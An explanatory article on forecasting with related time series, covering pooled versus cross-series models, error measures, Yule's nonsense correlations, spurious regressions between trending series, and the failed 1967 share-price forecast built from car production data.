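# Forecasting with related time series: when pooling helps and when shared trends mislead

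## Trends, correlation and two ways of combining series

Forecasting with related time series means predicting a quantity's future values from the records of other quantities as well as its own. A time series is a sequence of observations at successive times, such as a shop's weekly umbrella sales, a country's yearly car production or the closing price of a share. Organisations that forecast usually hold many series. A retailer has one for every product in every store, and a grid operator has one for every substation. *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2020) describes how forecasters treated each series as a separate dataset for decades. More recently, models that learn from a whole collection at once have won large public forecasting contests.

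Most economic and social series have trends, and two series with trends will usually correlate even if they are unrelated. This is a reason to distrust apparent relationships between series. Forecasts still often improve when one model covers many series.

### Levels, changes and trends

The level of a series is its value at a given date, and its change is the difference between that value and the previous one. If a shop sells 120 umbrellas one week and 126 the next, the second week's level is 126 and its change is 6. In symbols, the level at time $t$ is $y_t$ and the change is $y_t - y_{t-1}$.

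The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of paired numbers follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no linear association. If wet weeks tend to be weeks of high umbrella sales, rainfall and sales have a positive $r$. StatsRef's *Correlation and autocorrelation* warns about outliers and curved relationships. For example, electricity demand that peaks in both very cold and very hot weather can have an $r$ near zero with temperature, although temperature drives it. Trends cause a further problem in time series, because the formula uses each observation's difference from its own series' average. When two series both climb throughout the sample, both are below their averages early and above them late, so nearly every product in the numerator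 is positive and $r$ is large.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own past values. Daily temperature has a high autocorrelation at a lag of one day, because one warm day usually follows another. Successive rolls of a die have no autocorrelation. White noise is a series of unpredictable, uncorrelated shocks with constant variance.

Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary series as one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Such a series can still rise and fall. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives the example of the number of lynx furs the Hudson's Bay Company traded each year. The number swings widely as the lynx outgrow their food supply and die back, but the swings have no fixed length, so nobody can predict far ahead when a peak will come, and the series counts as stationary.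 Google's share price in 2015 was not stationary, but its daily changes were.

Trends come in two kinds that can look identical on a chart. A deterministic trend is a fixed function of time around which the series varies, for example weekly sales of $100 + 2t$ plus noise. A random walk is a series whose changes are unpredictable:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise. Share prices come close to this. Suppose roadworks cut one week's sales by 30. Around a fixed line, with independent noise, next week's expected sales are exactly what they would have been anyway. In a random walk the loss of 30 stays in every later level, because each level starts from the one before. Uncertainty behaves differently too. If the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, a forecast from a known line has error variance $\sigma^2$ at any distance ahead, while a forecast of a random walk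 $h$ steps ahead has error variance $h\sigma^2$.

A random walk has no built-in direction, but according to OTexts, it typically shows long stretches of apparent trend, up or down, and then changes direction unpredictably. Adding a constant to each step gives a random walk with drift, which rises or falls on average. Statisticians call the accumulated random steps a stochastic trend.

### Baselines and measures of error

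A baseline is a simple forecast that any other method should beat. The most common baseline is the last observed value, so the forecast for next week's umbrella sales is this week's sales. For series with a yearly pattern, the natural baseline is the value from the same period a year earlier. The forecast for this December, for example, is last December's figure.

Repeating the last value is a simple way to forecast, but it can be hard to beat. On a true random walk it is the best forecast in theory, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that a more complex method that appears to do better has done so by chance. For real business data, the forecasting textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on the last value.

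A fair comparison needs an out-of-sample test, in which the forecaster chooses and fits the model on data up to some date, then forecasts later dates and scores only those forecasts. Three scores are common in the literature.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses over $n$ forecasts, where $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast of $y_t$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2$$

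Misses of 2 and −4 give a mean squared error of $(4+16)/2 = 10$. Squaring makes large misses count heavily. The result also depends on the units, so in an average over a whole shop, a product that sells in thousands far outweighs one that sells in tens.

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed, removes the units. It divides the average absolute miss on the $h$ test dates by the average absolute miss that a baseline made within the $T$ training dates:

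$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

$m$ is 1 for the last-value baseline and 12 for the seasonal baseline on monthly data. If sales changed by an average of 10 units from week to week in the training data and the forecasts miss by an average of 8, the MASE is 0.8.

A forecast with a MASE above 1 is often no worse than the baseline. MASE usually divides by a one-step error, even when the forecasts reach many steps ahead. On a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the typical error grows with the square root of the distance, so the best possible forecast nine weeks ahead has a MASE of about 3. Even one step ahead, the test period may be more or less volatile than the training period. In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), for instance, the denominator comes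 from training data only, so the seasonal baseline's own MASE need not equal 1. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts electricity demand, scales differently and reports exactly 1.00 for its seasonal baseline and 0.58 for its own model. It is therefore safer to compare a model's MASE with the baseline's MASE on the same test dates.

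Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum \frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{(|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|)/2}$$

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200%. Despite its name, it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. When actual sales are 100, a forecast of 80 scores 22.2% and a forecast of 120 scores 18.2%. When actual sales are zero, forecasts of 1 and 1,000 both score 200%. Hyndman and Koehler advised against using it. It remains common, partly because the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, used it alongside MASE (Cerqueira et al., 2025, *ModelRadar*).

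### Shared parameters and cross-series inputs

People use the word "pooling" for two different things, and much confusion about related series comes from running them together.

One is fitting the same parameters to many series. A local model takes its parameters from one series only, so a shop with 100 products needs 100 of them. A global model has a single set of parameters for the whole collection. The simplest case is pooled regression. The forecaster cuts every series into short rows, each holding a few consecutive values and the value that came next, stacks the rows from all products into one table, and runs one regression on it. Usually some rescaling comes first, so that the bestsellers do not dominate the fit. With one past value as predictor, the model for product $i$ is

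$$y_{i,t} = c + \phi\, y_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

with the same $c$ and $\phi$ for every $i$. To forecast umbrellas, the forecaster puts in past umbrella sales and nothing else. Triebe and colleagues stress this point for their own global model, which forecasts each series without any interaction between them.

The other practice is using the past of one series to predict another, a cross-series input:

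$$y_{A,t} = c + \phi\, y_{A,t-1} + \beta\, y_{B,t-1} + \varepsilon_{A,t}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is zero if product B's past adds nothing to what product A's own past already gives. A vector autoregression extends the idea to a whole group, with an equation for each series that contains its own past and that of all the others. For 100 products and four past weeks, it has 40,000 coefficients besides the constants, compared with four in the pooled regression.

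A forecaster can adopt either practice without the other, or both.

| Model for umbrella sales | Source of the parameters | Inputs to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Umbrella sales | Past umbrella sales |
| Global | All products' sales | Past umbrella sales |
| Local with a cross-series input | Umbrella and battery sales | Past umbrella and battery sales |
| Global with cross-series inputs | All products' sales | Past sales of umbrellas and other products |

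Suppose a shop sells umbrellas and batteries, and each product's weekly sales are measured as the difference from their usual level. For both products, about 60% of this week's difference carries over to next week ($\phi = 0.6$), and a new shock is added. If the two products' shocks are independent, their sales are uncorrelated, and a scatter plot of one against the other shows no pattern.

A global model still helps, because the forecaster has to estimate $\phi$ without knowing that it is 0.6. With 20 weeks of data, the estimation error adds roughly 5% to the mean squared error of the forecast. Pooling both products gives 40 weeks of data and halves the added error to 2.5%. With 100 such products it falls to 0.05%. Independence between the products helps because each one adds new evidence about $\phi$. But the products must share a pattern of carry-over. If umbrellas had $\phi = 0.6$ and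 batteries had $\phi = 0$, with sales equally variable, the shared estimate would be near 0.3. This would add about 14% to the umbrella error and 9% to the battery error, far more than pooling could save.

Suppose the shop is instead in a town where storms drive sales of both products, because people buy umbrellas for the rain and batteries for the power cuts. $\phi$ is still 0.6 for each product, but the two shocks in any given week now have a correlation of 0.9, while shocks in different weeks are uncorrelated. Sales of the two products then also have a correlation of 0.9, and last week's battery sales have a correlation of 0.54 with this week's umbrella sales. Despite this correlation, adding last week's battery sales to the umbrella model would not improve the forecast. Last week's umbrella sales already contain all the information that last week's storm provides about this week, and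 neither product's past sales reflect this week's storm, so the true $\beta$ is zero. This week's battery sales would cut the mean squared error by 81%, but they aren't available when the forecast is due.

The opposite can also happen. If printer sales vary randomly, with no relation from one month to the next, and buyers return for ink three months later, printer and ink sales can be uncorrelated in the same month even though past printer sales predict ink sales very well.

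"Related" is ambiguous. Hewamalage and colleagues observed that papers on global models repeatedly required the series to be related without defining the term. In their own simulations, they defined it through the parameters of the process that generates the data. Their most closely related series come from one process run with different random seeds, so they share the same coefficients but have separate histories. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) even assume that the series are independent when they compare the error guarantees of local and global methods, and they leave dependent series to tools such as vector autoregression.

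One view is that correlations between the levels of two series do not show that the series are related, a suspicion that goes back to Udny Yule's 1926 example of Church of England marriages and death rates. Another is that some shared trends are real and worth keeping, because certain series each wander but never drift far apart (econometricians call this cointegration), and a forecaster who looks only at changes loses that information. Forecasters also disagree about whether to combine series. The traditional position is that each series is best forecast alone, since that makes the fewest assumptions about what the series have in common. Advocates of global models answer that a single series is usually too short to support much of a model, and that one model should be fitted to all the series, perhaps even when they come from unrelated fields. Others would go further and use other series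 as inputs, because events in one place often show up later in another.

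## The case for distrusting correlations between levels

Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) gives the standard illustration of how two unrelated series can correlate. It compares the Church of England's share of all marriages in each year from 1866 to 1911 with that year's death rate. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.9512.

By the usual significance test, this is overwhelming evidence of a real correlation. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the true correlation is zero. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. For $n$ independent pairs of observations with no true correlation, $r$ varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 46 years that is 0.147, so Yule's correlation was 6.45 standard deviations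 from zero. He put the odds against such a result at many millions to one.

A common explanation was that both series depended on time. Yule found this unsatisfying. "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor", he wrote. He thought time could only stand for some third quantity that drove both series, and that anyone with a little ingenuity could invent one. Someone might say, for instance, that scientific progress had drawn couples away from church weddings and had also saved lives. Yule himself believed that the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record. If so, the formula that put the odds against such a fluke at millions to one had to be badly wrong.

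That formula holds if each year's pair of figures is drawn independently of every other year's. In both series, however, each year's figure was close to the previous year's. Only one death rate in the first 23 years was below the average for the whole period, and only five in the last 23 years were above it.

Yule worked through an extreme case in which two quantities each follow a smooth wave that takes centuries to complete, with one wave a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle their correlation is exactly zero. A few decades of data cover so little of the cycle that each wave looks like a straight line. The two lines slope the same way in half of these windows, giving an $r$ close to +1, and opposite ways in the other half, giving an $r$ close to −1. Longer windows bring the extremes closer to zero, but the most common values of $r$ are always the ones furthest from the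 true value of zero. Yule also tried two waves with a true correlation of 0.5 and windows covering a fifth of the cycle. Nearly half of the windows gave an $r$ above 0.9, and about one in eight gave an $r$ below −0.8.

Economic series are not regular waves, and Yule said the example could only suggest an answer. But the example depends on short stretches of a wave usually tilting up or down, and short stretches of a random walk usually do too. If a ten-step random walk starts above its own average, it will probably end below it. The correlation between its first and last deviations from that average is −0.58, compared with −0.11 for white noise. Two tilted samples will correlate strongly, positively if they tilt the same way and negatively if they don't.

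Yule checked this by hand with playing cards and numbered counters. He used the draws as white noise and their running totals as random walks. He calculated 600 correlations of each kind between unrelated samples of ten values. Their standard deviation was 0.32 for white noise and 0.51 for random walks, and 11% of the white-noise correlations were beyond ±0.5, compared with 40% of the random-walk correlations. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) reproduces another of Yule's experiments, which used series whose changes were autocorrelated, so that a rise usually followed a rise. Those correlations clustered near +1 and −1, as they did for the waves.

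### Two fixed trends

Deterministic trends and random walks both produce false correlations, but in different ways, and more data affects them differently. The arithmetic is easier for deterministic trends. Suppose a shop's weekly sales of umbrellas and of birdseed each rise by half a unit a week, with independent noise of standard deviation 2:

$$x_t = 0.5t + u_t, \qquad y_t = 0.5t + v_t$$

Over 40 weeks, the straight line alone has a variance of $0.5^2 \times (40^2-1)/12 = 33.3$, and the noise adds 4 to each series. The noise terms are independent, so the covariance between the two series comes entirely from the lines and is also about 33.3. Therefore

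$$r \approx \frac{33.3}{33.3+4} = 0.89$$

The weekly changes are $0.5 + u_t - u_{t-1}$ for umbrellas and $0.5 + v_t - v_{t-1}$ for birdseed. The 0.5 is now a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation, and the noise in one series is independent of the noise in the other. So the changes are uncorrelated.

More data makes the correlation between the levels more misleading. With 20 weeks $r$ would be about 0.68, and with 100 weeks about 0.98, because the variance of the trend line grows with the square of the sample length while the variance of the noise stays at 4. Johansen proves that for any series with linear trends, $r$ goes to +1 if the slopes have the same sign and to −1 if they have opposite signs, however the deviations from trend are related. Suppose the two products compete for shelf space and their noise terms have a correlation of −0.9, so that in most weeks one product sells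 above its trend while the other sells below. The correlation between their levels over 40 weeks would still be about +0.80.

### Two random walks

A random walk without drift has no slope, so the calculation above doesn't apply to it. Correlations between random walks mislead because each shock stays in every later level. Keeping only every hundredth value of a 10,000-step random walk leaves a random walk of 100 larger steps with almost the same shape. The correlation between two such walks is therefore nearly the same whether the analyst uses all 10,000 points or only 100 of them, so $r$ varies about as much across pairs of long random walks as across pairs of short ones.

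The econometrician Peter Phillips proved this in 1986. In Johansen's notation, as the sample grows, the distribution of $r$ for two independent random walks approaches that of

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (B_x(u)-\bar{B}_x)(B_y(u)-\bar{B}_y)\,du}{\sqrt{\int_0^1 (B_x(u)-\bar{B}_x)^2\,du\,\int_0^1 (B_y(u)-\bar{B}_y)^2\,du}}$$

where $B_x$ and $B_y$ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of random walks, and the bars are their averages. This is just the formula for a correlation with integrals in place of sums. It does not simplify to zero or to any other number. It is still random, and it can take any value between −1 and +1.

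*Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) derived the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks. It is 0.2405, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. In the paper's simulation of random walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to +0.83. *Yule's "nonsense correlation"* (Ernst, Rogers and Zhou, 2025) calculated the higher moments, up to the sixteenth, and used them to produce the first approximation to the whole distribution. For finite samples, *Yule's "nonsense correlation" for Gaussian random walks* (Ernst, Huang and Viens, 2021) showed that the gap between the actual correlation and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the limit describes fairly short series well. The correlations between Yule's ten-step random walks had a standard deviation of 0.51, close to the limiting value of 0.49.

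Yule was therefore wrong to expect that a longer record would always show that a correlation was a coincidence. It does for his waves, which keep returning to the same average, but two random walks are as likely to have a correlation of 0.7 over a century as over a decade.

The significance test gets worse with more data. For a correlation, the usual test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

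and analysts treat values beyond about ±2 as significant. With independent observations and no true correlation, $r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which cancels the $\sqrt{n}$ in the formula, so $t$ stays small. With random walks $r$ doesn't shrink, and so $t$ grows with the square root of the sample length. A correlation of 0.5 gives a $t$ of 4 with 50 observations and 41 with 5,000. Phillips proved that $t$ grows without limit, and simulations agree. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, tested pairs of independent random walks at the 5% level and found a "significant" relationship in 77% of pairs with 100 observations, 90% with 500 and 98% with 10,000.

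Random walks without drift probably don't fully explain Yule's correlation of 0.95 between weddings and deaths. That value is outside the range that contains 95% of the correlations between such walks, and only 16 of his 600 hand-drawn correlations were beyond ±0.9. The share of church weddings fell almost without a break for years, more like a straight line or a random walk with drift. Johansen shows that $r$ again goes to +1 or −1 when both series have drift. He gets the same limit for cointegrated series, whose relationship is real, so an analyst cannot tell from a very high $r$ which of these cases applies.

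### Regressions between unrelated series

The problem became famous in economics through regressions. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) were puzzled by how often respected journals published equations that fitted the data almost perfectly but had strongly autocorrelated errors. Newbold had recently seen how easily an analyst could find a false relationship while working with George Box on a model of share prices. The most extreme published equation they had seen had an $R^2$ of 0.99, meaning that the regression accounted for 99% of the series' variance, and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.093. The Durbin–Watson statistic, the usual check on the errors, is near 2 when they have no autocorrelation from one period to the next and near 0 when each error is almost the same as the one before.

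Granger and Newbold simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. The average absolute value of $t$ was 4.5, compared with the 0.8 or so expected if the usual test were valid, and about three-quarters of the pairs appeared significantly related. They estimated that an analyst who wanted a true 5% error rate would have to require a $t$ of 11.2 instead of 2.

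They then regressed a series on one to five others, all independent of it and of each other. They ran 100 simulations of each case, again with 50 observations, and tested whether the predictors had any joint effect. They used both pure random walks and random walks with independent noise added at each date, and they thought the second kind described many economic series better. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which the test was significant at the 5% level.

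| Unrelated predictors | Random walks: levels | Random walks: changes | Random walks plus noise: levels | Random walks plus noise: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 2 | 78 | 4 | 81 | 12 |
| 3 | 93 | 2 | 82 | 7 |
| 4 | 95 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 5 | 96 | 6 | 90 | 13 |

With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the test almost never gave the right answer. The average $R^2$, adjusted for the number of predictors, rose from 0.26 with one predictor to 0.59 with five, so the model would have appeared to improve as a researcher added variables.

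Testing changes instead of levels removed most of the false relationships between pure random walks. The false positive rates ranged from 2% to 10%, about what one would expect from only 100 simulations of a test with a 5% error rate. But taking changes is not a complete remedy. For random walks plus noise, the changes still gave false positives about twice as often as they should have, because the added noise raises one change and lowers the next, which makes the changes autocorrelated.

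Granger and Newbold also cited a real example, D. K. Sheppard's regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947 to 1962. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.99 in levels, with a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.59, but fell to −0.03 in changes, which means that the predictors explained essentially none of the variation.

A referee objected that models built on good economic theory, with only a few well-chosen variables, would be safer. Granger and Newbold agreed in principle, but replied that economic theories are rarely precise about the delay between a cause and its effect, and usually don't specify how the errors should behave over time. Theory therefore gives little protection against spurious correlations between levels.

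Granger and Newbold's term "spurious regression" is still used, and many writers now use "spurious correlation" similarly, to mean a large sample correlation between unrelated series caused by trends or autocorrelation. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner instead reserve "spurious" for correlation between two series that both depend on a hidden third one, and they call Yule's phenomenon "volatile" correlation.

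In *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, Phillips later defended regressions of this kind in a limited sense, arguing that a trending series can have a valid regression representation in terms of other series that are statistically independent of it. Over any given sample, a random walk traces one particular curve, and a combination of other wandering curves can fit it, much as a polynomial in time can. This helps explain why the fit is so good, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because the next shocks to the two series will be independent however well the past curves matched.

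### Stationary series can mislead too

Correlations can mislead even when the series are stationary, because the formula $1/\sqrt{n}$ is valid only for observations that are independent over time, and a stationary series can be strongly autocorrelated.

The size of the effect is easy to derive. Take two independent stationary series in which fractions $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ of each week's deviation carry over to the next week. Rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1, so that $r$ is roughly the average of the products $x_t y_t$. If the products were uncorrelated over time, the variance of their average would be $1/n$. But the first series has an autocorrelation of $\phi^k$ at a lag of $k$ weeks and the second has $\phi^{*k}$, so products $k$ weeks apart have a correlation of $(\phi\phi^*)^k$. Adding these up over all lags gives

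$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(\phi\phi^*)^k\right] = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi\phi^*}{1-\phi\phi^*}$$

Granger and Newbold took this formula from a 1954 book by the statistician Maurice Kendall. When both series have the same carry-over, the inflation factor is $(1+\phi^2)/(1-\phi^2)$. At $\phi = 0.9$ it is $1.81/0.19$, or about 9.5. Fifty weekly observations then provide roughly as much information about the correlation as five independent ones, and the standard deviation of $r$ is 0.44, compared with 0.14 for fifty independent observations. Granger and Newbold point out that with only 20 observations and any $\phi$ above 0.86, the distribution of $r$ cannot have a single peak at zero.

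Granger and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating each case 1,000 times. The table shows their false-positive rates for the usual 5% test next to the inflation factor.

| Carry-over $\phi$ in both series | Inflation factor | Independent observations equivalent to 50 | False positives, $n = 100$ | False positives, $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 30 | 13% | 12% |
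| 0.75 | 3.6 | 14 | 29% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 (random walk) | no finite value | none | 77% | 98% |

The correlation between two independent stationary series shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, unlike the correlation between two random walks. Ernst, Rogers and Zhou proved this for Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, the continuous-time counterpart of autocorrelated stationary series. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025), in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*, extended the result to correlated pairs, for which $r$ settles at the true value. But for independent pairs the threshold for significance shrinks at the same rate as $r$, so the error rate hardly depends on the sample size. At $\phi = 0.9$, a test on 10,000 observations is still wrong about half the time, although the correlations that pass it are tiny. An analyst with a large sample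 who looks at the size of $r$ as well as its p-value would not be badly misled. With 50 or 100 observations, as in much economic data, the false correlations are large as well as significant.

Standard errors that allow for autocorrelation reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the same simulations, one widely used correction lowered the error rate from 52% to 31% at $\phi = 0.9$ with 100 observations.

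If either series is white noise, $\phi\phi^*$ is zero and the formula gives an inflation factor of 1, however persistent the other series is. In the simulations, the false-positive rate in such cases stayed between about 4% and 7%, even when the other series was a random walk. This is one reason statisticians often prewhiten a series, or filter out its autocorrelation, before correlating it with another.

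### Ranks and distances

The ordinary correlation coefficient is sensitive to outliers and measures only straight-line association, but two papers from November 2026 show that replacing it with one of the most popular alternatives doesn't avoid the problem of misleading correlations between levels.

Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied two measures that use only the order of the values. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the ranks of the observations. Kendall's coefficient is the share of date pairs between which the two series moved in the same direction, minus the share between which they moved in opposite directions. For independent random walks, neither coefficient converges to zero as the series get longer. The variance of Spearman's coefficient tends to 0.222, slightly below the 0.241 of the ordinary correlation,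 and that of Kendall's tends to 0.108.

Kendall's smaller variance is no real advantage. Kendall's coefficient also has less than half the variance of Spearman's when observations are independent, and its threshold for significance is correspondingly lower. In simulations with 2,000 observations, the usual 5% tests gave significant results for about 94% of pairs of independent random walks with either measure. Ranking doesn't remove the problem because the ranks of a series that drifts upward also drift upward.

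Distance correlation can detect curved relationships that $r$ misses. It compares the gaps between all pairs of observations in one series with the corresponding gaps in the other, and for independent draws from a population, its true value is zero only if the two variables are independent. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, calculated it for 2,000 pairs of independent random walks at each of seven lengths. The average was 0.51 with 50 observations and 0.50 with 5,000. For the steps of the same walks, the average fell from 0.24 with 50 observations to 0.025 with 5,000.

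Permutation tests also give false positives on levels, though many analysts trust them because they need few assumptions. The analyst shuffles the dates of one series many times, recalculates the measure each time, and checks whether the actual value is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. For levels of independent random walks, the test at the 5% level found a relationship in 94% of pairs with 100 observations, and in all 300 pairs at both 500 and 2,000 observations. For the steps, it found one about 5% of the time, as it should. The test fails on levels because shuffling destroys the trends in one series, so the analyst compares the result for two random walks with results for a random walk and a series with no trend.

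Correlation tests can use thresholds that are right for random walks. Xie and Zhu estimate that a 5% test would need a Spearman coefficient beyond ±0.81 or a Kendall coefficient beyond ±0.60, and in their simulations these cut-offs gave error rates close to 5%. But the corrected tests will miss many real relationships. Xie and Zhu construct two random walks in which each step of one is an exact function of the corresponding step of the other, though the steps are uncorrelated. Even with unlimited data, the corrected tests would detect that relationship only 5% of the time. The thresholds also depend on the series being random walks without drift, and an analyst with a few dozen observations can rarely be sure that they are.

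### One index against 52,075 series

In *No evidence for an association between gender equality and pathogen prevalence*, Koplenig and Wolfer (2022) found that correlations between levels were slightly more misleading in real series than in simulated random walks. They were responding to a 2017 paper by the psychologists Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann, which linked falling gender inequality in the United States between 1951 and 2013 to falling rates of infectious disease, with a correlation of 0.77.

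Koplenig and Wolfer first replaced disease with other series. American gender inequality had a correlation of 0.64 with the price of lighting in Britain, 0.82 with Swedish military spending, 0.93 with fatal airliner accidents and 0.95 with the share of China's population living in the countryside. All were significant at $p < 0.001$. The original paper had also controlled for unemployment, climatic stress and whether the country was at war. With those controls, the partial correlation was 0.68 for the British price of lighting and 0.69 for disease. Such controls don't help unless they happen to remove the trend.

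To show that they had not simply picked amusing examples, they correlated the inequality index with 52,075 series. Of these, 10,000 were running totals of coin flips, 10,000 were simulated random walks, and 32,075 were real series from the website Our World in Data, on subjects from farming to technology. At the stricter 1% level, more than 77% of the simulated series and more than 82% of the real ones were significantly correlated with gender inequality. Among 217 series on meat production in different countries and regions, the typical correlation had an absolute value of 0.91.

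The 52,075 correlations are not independent, because they all involve the same strongly trending index and many of the real series overlap. An index with a weaker trend would have produced fewer false positives, so the 82% is best read as the background rate for this particular index, which is what a reader needs to judge the original claim. If about 82% of unrelated series reach significance, a significant result can raise the odds of a real relationship by a factor of at most $1/0.82$, or about 1.2, even if every truly related series also reaches significance. A 10% chance that the disease theory is true would then rise to about 12%. A significant result from a valid test at the 1% level could raise the odds by a factor of up to 100.

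When Koplenig and Wolfer used yearly changes instead of levels, 1.07% of the correlations were significant at the 1% level, almost exactly what chance would produce. Changes in disease and changes in gender inequality had a correlation of −0.22 (p = 0.09), in the opposite direction to the original claim. Two components of the inequality index, the number of women in Congress and the gender wage gap, also had a much weaker correlation in changes (0.14) than in levels (0.94).

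## A test case: forecasting share prices from car production

The share-price model that alerted Newbold to false relationships came from a London firm, Scientific Control Systems. In *Lagged Relationships in Economic Forecasting*, Coen, Gomme and Kendall (1969) reported that British car production and raw-material prices could predict the *Financial Times* index of ordinary shares about a year and a half ahead. Gomme had brought the idea to the firm in December 1966, after an earlier equation of his had predicted that summer's fall in the market. Kendall's 1954 book contains the formula for how autocorrelation inflates the variance of a correlation.

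### Building the equation

They considered 18 quarterly series that might lead the share index, from bank lending and unemployment to brick production. They drew series on transparent sheets at similar scales, laid one sheet over another and slid it along the time axis until the bumps matched. When they shifted the British car production series six quarters later, it matched the American Standard and Poor's share index so closely that they found it "difficult to believe" that this was chance.

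Next they subtracted a fitted straight line from each series and calculated cross-correlations, the correlations between one series and another at each delay. Most of the matches they had seen by eye appeared again, but this was weak confirmation because both methods used the same data.

They then entered each promising series in a regression at several delays around its largest cross-correlation, and a computer program discarded the redundant ones. The regression itself used levels, adjusted only for the time of year. Early in 1967 they settled on this equation, fitted to the 51 quarters from spring 1954 to the end of 1966:

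$$\text{shares}_t = 653 + 0.00047\,\text{cars}_{t-6} - 6.13\,\text{commodities}_{t-7}$$

Here "cars" is the number of cars produced in a quarter and "commodities" is an index of raw-material prices. An extra 100,000 cars was associated with a share index 47 points higher six quarters later. The equation accounted for 90% of the variance of the share index, and the two coefficients had $t$-values of 14.1 and −9.9, far above the usual threshold of 2 in magnitude.

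### The forecast for 1967

The equation pointed to a fall in the market before the end of 1967, on the scale of a serious recession. The published coefficients and data imply these forecasts:

| Quarter of 1967 | Forecast | Actual index |
|---|---|---|
| First | 319 | 318.5 |
| Second | 341 | 343.1 |
| Third | 321 | 360.8 |
| Fourth | 303 | 397.8 |

The equation's first two forecasts were almost exact. It then predicted a fall, but the market kept rising, and by the fourth quarter the forecast was 95 points too low. The index ended 1968 at 506.4, according to *Indices* (1969), a table of market prices in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

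Coen and colleagues conceded that this looked like "a spectacular failure", but said they had correctly forecast a major sterling crisis, which forced the government to devalue the pound in November 1967. They argued that the government would normally have met such a crisis with measures that hurt share prices, and that this time it had not done so at once. That may be true, but the equation includes neither the pound nor government policy. They interpreted its forecast of share prices as a sign of a crisis, and that forecast was wrong.

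They then looked for more variables. One new equation, in annual changes, added bank lending and accounted for 61% of the variance. It also used car production from 12 quarters earlier, but the coefficient was now negative, so higher car production predicted lower share prices. To explain an earlier boom, they had tried a "euphoria index". In a rising market, this was the rise in share prices since the last trough multiplied by the number of quarters since then. The index improved the fit, but it includes the current share price, which the equation is supposed to explain.

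The market eventually fell. Davenport (1969), in *The year in the City*, dated the peak to 15 January 1969, when the index was at 520. Coen and colleagues presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society that same day. In a note added to the published discussion, they reported that the index had dropped to 423 by 13 May, and said that they would have expected a fall if the authorities succeeded in cutting bank lending. The original forecast was still wrong, because the fall began more than a year late, and even at its low point of 357 the index was well above the 303 that the equation gave for the end of 1967.

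### The authors' defence

Coen and colleagues knew that trends could produce false correlations, so they reworked some equations in logarithms and in annual changes, and relied on a result only when different methods agreed. They also pointed out that Gomme's first equation, from autumn 1965, had predicted the 1966 fall, and that equations of the later type, fitted only to data up to 1960, gave good forecasts up to 1967.

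The 1966 forecast was a real success, but it was only one forecast. The others are less impressive than they look because they were not out-of-sample tests. Their coefficients came from early data, but the researchers had chosen the variables and delays after seeing the later data too.

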